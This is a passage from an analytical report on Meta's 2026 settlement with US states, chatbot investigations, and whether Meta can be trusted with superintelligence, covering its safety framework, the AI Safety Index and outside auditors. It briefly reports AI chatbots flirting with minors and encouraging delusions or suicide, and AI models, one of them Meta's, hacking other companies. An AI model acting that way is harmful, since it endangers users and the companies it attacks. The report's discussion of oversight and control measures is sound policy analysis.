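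The omission was probably deliberate. The judgment's definition of a "New SMP Entrant" (SMP stands for social media platform) excludes services whose primary function is AI or chatbots, so the lawyers had given chatbots at least some thought. The states had also sued in 2023 over social media features and built their trial around them, which gave the lawyers a reason to leave chatbots out of the rest of the judgment.

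Some of the general terms could still affect chatbots inside Instagram and Facebook. The night block should stop a teenager from opening them after midnight. The daily limit may do little, because messaging time does not count towards it and Meta put its chatbots among users' direct messages. The most useful term for a future chatbot case may be the ban on false or misleading statements about safety features. If Meta told parents that its chatbots would not flirt with teenagers, and the chatbots did, the states could argue that the company had broken a court order. They would first have to persuade the judge that a limit on a chatbot counts as a safety feature under the ban.

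Whether the states can still sue over past chatbot conversations depends on the release, the part of the settlement that lists the claims they gave up. Colorado describes those claims as covering addictive features, harm to young users' mental health and misleading statements about safety. Meta could argue that a chatbot inside Instagram falls under all of these. But the release makes an exception for investigations named in a Colorado letter of August 25, the day before the settlement. The letter's contents are not public. The exception suggests that at least one state wanted to preserve an investigation. Chatbots would be an obvious subject, though the letter could just as well concern something else. Around the time of the settlement, Weiser said that "AI chatbots pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

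### The Texas investigation and the FTC study

On August 26, Texas announced its own settlement with Meta for more than $1 billion. Klibanoff (2026) reports in the Texas Tribune that the terms include stricter age verification, a two-hour daily limit for teenagers, a nighttime mode and silenced notifications during school hours. These closely match the national terms. Neither Klibanoff nor the Kerr County Lead mentions Ken Paxton's investigation of therapist chatbots, opened a year earlier, and none of the terms they describe deals with fake licenses or promises of confidentiality.

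Paxton does not appear to have announced an outcome of that investigation. He may have let it lapse, he may still be pursuing it, or the settlement's release may cover it. A settlement over addictive design would be an odd way to resolve a claim that chatbots posed as psychologists, but companies that pay this much often ask for a broad release. Texas has not publicly established that Meta's therapist characters broke the law.

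The FTC does not appear to have published a report from its 6(b) study by early December 2026, although the companies' sworn answers were due in the fall of 2025. The delay is not unusual. In December 2020, the agency ordered social media and video streaming companies to answer similar questions, and it published its report in September 2024. Any figures Meta supplied on how often minors received sexual replies are therefore still not public.

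### Other chatbot companies and Congress

States have moved faster against OpenAI than against Meta over chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed on October 14, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. States have also filed in the bankruptcy of Character.AI, the other target of the Texas investigation, and may have to compete with other creditors for any money. The FTC also opened an investigation of AI companies in 2026, separate from its study, but it is unclear whether Meta is one of them.

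The states could sue Meta under the same kind of law used in the suits against OpenAI, so the lack of a similar suit probably reflects priorities and evidence more than legal power. Most of these offices had spent years preparing the social media case. The complaints against OpenAI also describe harm to users, whereas much of the public evidence about Meta's chatbots and children comes from adults posing as teenagers.

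Torrez wants legislators to act as well. Days before the Oakland trial began, he was drafting a bill to extend New Mexico's child safety protections to AI chatbots. The bill would not depend on the outcome of Meta's appeal. After the national settlement, he told Gioino that Congress had "watched states do this work one courtroom at a time for long enough" and should make the protections law for every child in the country. Congress has been slow to regulate even social media. The Kids Online Safety Act, which covers social media, got out of committee in March 2026 and then stalled, as it had in earlier years. But Phillip Yannella, a privacy lawyer, told Gioino that the bill did seem to be moving forward.

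## Whether the chatbot record is a reason to distrust Meta with more powerful AI

Meta is trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, and wants to give it to billions of people. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (August 10, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg explained how he thinks the company can do this safely. None of the regulators who acted over the chatbots appears to have commented on Meta's goal, so anyone who treats the chatbots as a reason to distrust Meta with superintelligence is going further than the regulators did. The closest comment came in the attorneys general's joint letter of 2025, which told the companies "We wish you success in the race for AI dominance", as the Tennessee Attorney General noted.

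### Zuckerberg's plan and its critics

Zuckerberg's main fear is that one company, government or AI will control superintelligence. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discuss. He wants to spread the technology so widely that people's AI agents compete with and check one another. He defines alignment as making each agent share its user's goals instead of Meta's, within legal and safety boundaries. If AI systems start to improve themselves, he says labs should watch their objectives and adjust at any sign of harmful behavior.

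Zuckerberg also wrote that nobody, including himself, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence, so Meta is giving its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. This is a real concession from a founder who controls the company. But he did not say that the board could block a release, and he can probably replace directors who disagree with him. The board's new power also covers only releases, although he wrote that the most dangerous scenario would be labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves.

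Two critics of Meta's AI plans cited evidence other than its chatbots. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton judged the plans by Meta's social media record. He wrote that Zuckerberg had sold Facebook with a similar promise of empowerment, and pointed to the New Mexico ruling that Meta had created a public nuisance. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, cited recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, hacked other companies. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes him asking why Meta thinks that it, or anyone, could control something far more capable.

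Zuckerberg does not seem to have answered an argument about the chatbots either, but he rejects its conclusion. According to Kanchwala's *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'*, he argued in September that labs already have good reasons to make AI safe, because users will resist agents that do not act as they intend and companies face heavy liability for harm. He said Meta had delayed its model Muse by several months to strengthen safety and security, and had not asked other labs to do the same.

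### From the chatbots to trust

The argument for distrust is that Meta approved chatbot rules that exposed children to harm and changed them only when outsiders found out. Because the same leaders run its more powerful systems under the same incentives, the argument goes, its voluntary promises about those systems deserve little trust.

Meta confirmed that the internal chatbot standards were authentic, so nobody disputes that the company approved them. The harm is less well documented, but the argument for distrust does not need a count of injured children, because Meta accepted a serious risk that its own staff had warned about.

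Meta changed its products, mostly after exposure. It removed the worst passages when Reuters asked about them. Some later changes, such as suspending teenagers' access to AI characters, went well beyond what the press had forced. In July 2026 Meta announced alerts for parents whose children discuss suicide or self-harm with its AI (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). By then the company was defending itself in court, so it is hard to tell how voluntary these steps were.

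A company that repairs its product when caught is better than one that doesn't, but this worked for chatbots because any reporter with an Instagram account could test them. Outsiders cannot test a model that Meta is still training or uses only internally, and retraining a model after it has helped someone carry out a biological attack would not undo the damage.

The claim that the same leaders are in charge is right about Zuckerberg, who still controls Meta. The company's habits may also have persisted. *Whistleblower Says Mark Zuckerberg Is Only Pretending to Care About Child Safety* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety engineer, testified in August 2026 that his warnings about child safety were ignored. The claim is unproven for leaders below Zuckerberg, because responsibility for catastrophic risk now lies with a Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and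 Risk, not with the departments that approved the chatbot standards.

Meta's incentives look much the same with more powerful AI. Users' trust and legal liability both mattered to Meta when its staff approved the chatbot standards, and neither stopped them. A chatbot that agreed to romantic role-play was often doing what the user asked, so making agents serve their users' goals would not have solved the problem. On liability, the states showed a 2023 Meta slide at trial that read "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." The Instagram design director who co-wrote the slides did not remember writing that one, according to Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). One slide is weak evidence of company policy, and the size of the settlement may have changed how Meta weighs fines. But no company could pay for a large enough disaster, so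 the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent against the worst harms.

### Objections

The case for distrusting Meta with more powerful AI rests mainly on Meta's own document, and the New Mexico judge has since made a short finding about the chatbots too. The case therefore holds even though letters and inquiries are not findings and the signatures of 44 attorneys general are not proof.

Attorneys general also have political motives, since most are elected and fighting a large company over children's safety is popular. Calvert described them as taking "public victory laps" after the settlement, and noted a criticism that some of its terms would have violated the First Amendment if a statute had imposed them. Politics may explain why officials chose Meta and used such strong language, but it does not change what Meta's staff approved, which officials from both parties objected to.

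Comparing Meta with other companies weakens the argument more. The attorneys general warned 11 other companies in the same letter, and states have since sued OpenAI over its chatbot. If a bad record with young users is a reason for distrust, OpenAI may deserve as much distrust as Meta. Meta stands out because it permitted the conduct in writing, but only Meta's rules have become public, so it is unclear whether they were unusual. The chatbot record is a reason to distrust Meta, but poor evidence that its competitors deserve more trust.

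Meta might also handle catastrophic risk much better than it handled flirting chatbots, because the work is more technical, different people do it, and a catastrophe would hurt Meta too. The chatbot standards are evidence about what happens when staff warn of a risk and managers want a more engaging product, but not about whether Meta can measure a model's ability to help make a weapon. That evidence matters for powerful AI wherever safety depends on managers' judgment, as much of it does in Meta's plans for catastrophic risk.

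### Meta's safety framework

Meta announced those plans, along with a safety report on its model Muse Spark, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026). The plans are in the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The framework does not cover risks such as romantic conversations with children, which Meta leaves to its wider governance.

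Meta works out how each of its most advanced, or "frontier", models could contribute to a catastrophe. It then usually tests a version without safety measures to see how dangerous the model would be at worst. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a risk level, which determines the safeguards Meta must add before it can consider deployment. Once these are in place, staff assess the remaining risk. One of the two officials then approves the model, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards.

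This system is better than the one that produced the chatbot standards because it makes particular officials responsible and Meta has published it. Meta also promises to report publicly on each frontier release, including test results and the reasons for deploying the model, and to publish a description of how it intends its models to behave. Outsiders could compare that description with what a model does, which they could not do with the chatbot standards until someone leaked them.

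But people inside Meta still make all the important decisions, as they did when the chatbot standards passed an internal review. The company brings in outside experts "where appropriate", and it decides when that is. Employees will be able to report violations anonymously, with protection from retaliation, but every report will go to the internal governance team and the two officials who run the process. The Chief AI Officer would therefore receive any report that they had wrongly approved a model.

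### The AI Safety Index

The most recent outside comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to June 3 from public documents, benchmark results and a survey, which Meta answered. Seven AI researchers and governance experts graded each company in six areas against absolute standards, and the institute averaged their grades. Meta came fourth with a D+, or 1.32 on a scale where an A is 4.0, up from sixth with a D in the previous edition.

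| Area | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | D+ | C+ | C | C | F |
| Risk assessment | D+ | C+ | C+ | C+ | D- |
| Current harms | D- | B- | C | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | C- | B- | C+ | C | D |
| Existential safety | F | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | B | C | C- | F |
| Information sharing | D+ | B+ | B- | B- | D |

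Meta did best on its safety framework. The index credits it with more detail on identifying risks, but recommends measurable thresholds and a way to audit the framework. Meta's F for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI, is alarming but not unusual, since six of the nine companies got one.

The chatbots may have contributed to the D- for current harms, because one of that area's nine indicators is how companies respond to harms their AI allegedly caused. Treating that grade as separate confirmation would be double counting. The criticism of Meta's treatment of whistleblowers is more useful here. The index describes Meta's written policy as reasonable but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement and "other suppression of dissent". Meta's framework depends on employees reporting violations, so this weakness could directly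 affect catastrophic risk.

The Future of Life Institute is not neutral. Aguirre wants governments to pause advanced AI development. Two of the index's indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on building superintelligence. A company with Meta's aims was unlikely to sign. The outside panel reduces the problem. A general bias towards strictness would also lower every company's grades, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the grades. The index predates Zuckerberg's promise to involve the board, which might have raised Meta's governance grade.

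### A bar on Meta, checks on Meta or checks on everyone

To justify barring Meta from leading AI development, its critics would have to show that whoever led instead would be safer. They cannot show this from the chatbot record, and the index supports it only partly, since it ranks three companies above Meta and five below. None of the regulators has asked for such a bar.

The case for binding outside checks on Meta is much stronger, because it requires showing only that Meta's internal review failed at something serious and that outsiders had to find the failure. Meta has been slow to accept even voluntary checks. In June 2026 the White House was still urging it to join a review program to which OpenAI, Google and others already submitted their models (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). In his August essay, Zuckerberg proposed that labs give the government unfinished versions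 of new models, but opposed a rigid review process for every case. His proposal would help officials find security flaws early but would not let them stop a release.

Justifying checks on every developer requires evidence about the whole industry, and the index provides more of it than Meta's chatbots do. No company scored above a C+, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting alternative. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute had already blamed the industry's poor grades on a lack of regulation.

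Competition is another reason to apply limits to every company. When it settled with the states, Meta (2026) said that its new protections for teenagers would be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too. The claim was self-serving, since Meta would like its rivals to face the same limits, but it is sound and applies to AI. If only one lab has to delay a dangerous model, its users can move to a lab that does not.

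### The auditor as a model

The consent judgment of August 2026 includes a check that does not depend on trusting Meta. The independent auditor can examine relevant data, systems and records, question employees and report to a bipartisan committee of attorneys general, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). If an auditor with this access had covered the chatbots in the spring of 2025, it could have requested and read the chatbot standards, and the states that wrote to Meta in May would not have had to wait for a leak.

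Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, reports that Meta whistleblowers and others regard the auditor as a key part of the settlement, though nobody thinks the arrangement is perfect. Much of the reporting under the settlement is confidential, so the public will get summaries and have to rely on the attorneys general to act on the rest. The auditor also has no right to legally privileged material. Meta's lawyers helped approve the chatbot standards, so in a similar case the company could try to withhold some of the most revealing documents as privileged.

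The audit also does not cover the settlement's ban on misleading statements about safety. California presented both the ban and the auditor as gains from the settlement, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). The auditor may find that a safeguard does not work, but the states themselves will have to check whether Meta told parents that it did. This gap matters because Meta's public assurances about its chatbots differed so much from its internal rules.

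An auditor for frontier AI would need stronger powers than the settlement's auditor, which checks features that teenagers already use and that a court can order Meta to fix later. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the auditor would have to see the test results before the model's release and be able to delay it. Meta says it already works with outside evaluators, so giving them access is feasible, but it would be harder to give someone outside the company the power to overrule it. The states needed almost three years of litigation to get an auditor for Instagram and Facebook, and Congress or a state legislature would probably have to create one for AI models.
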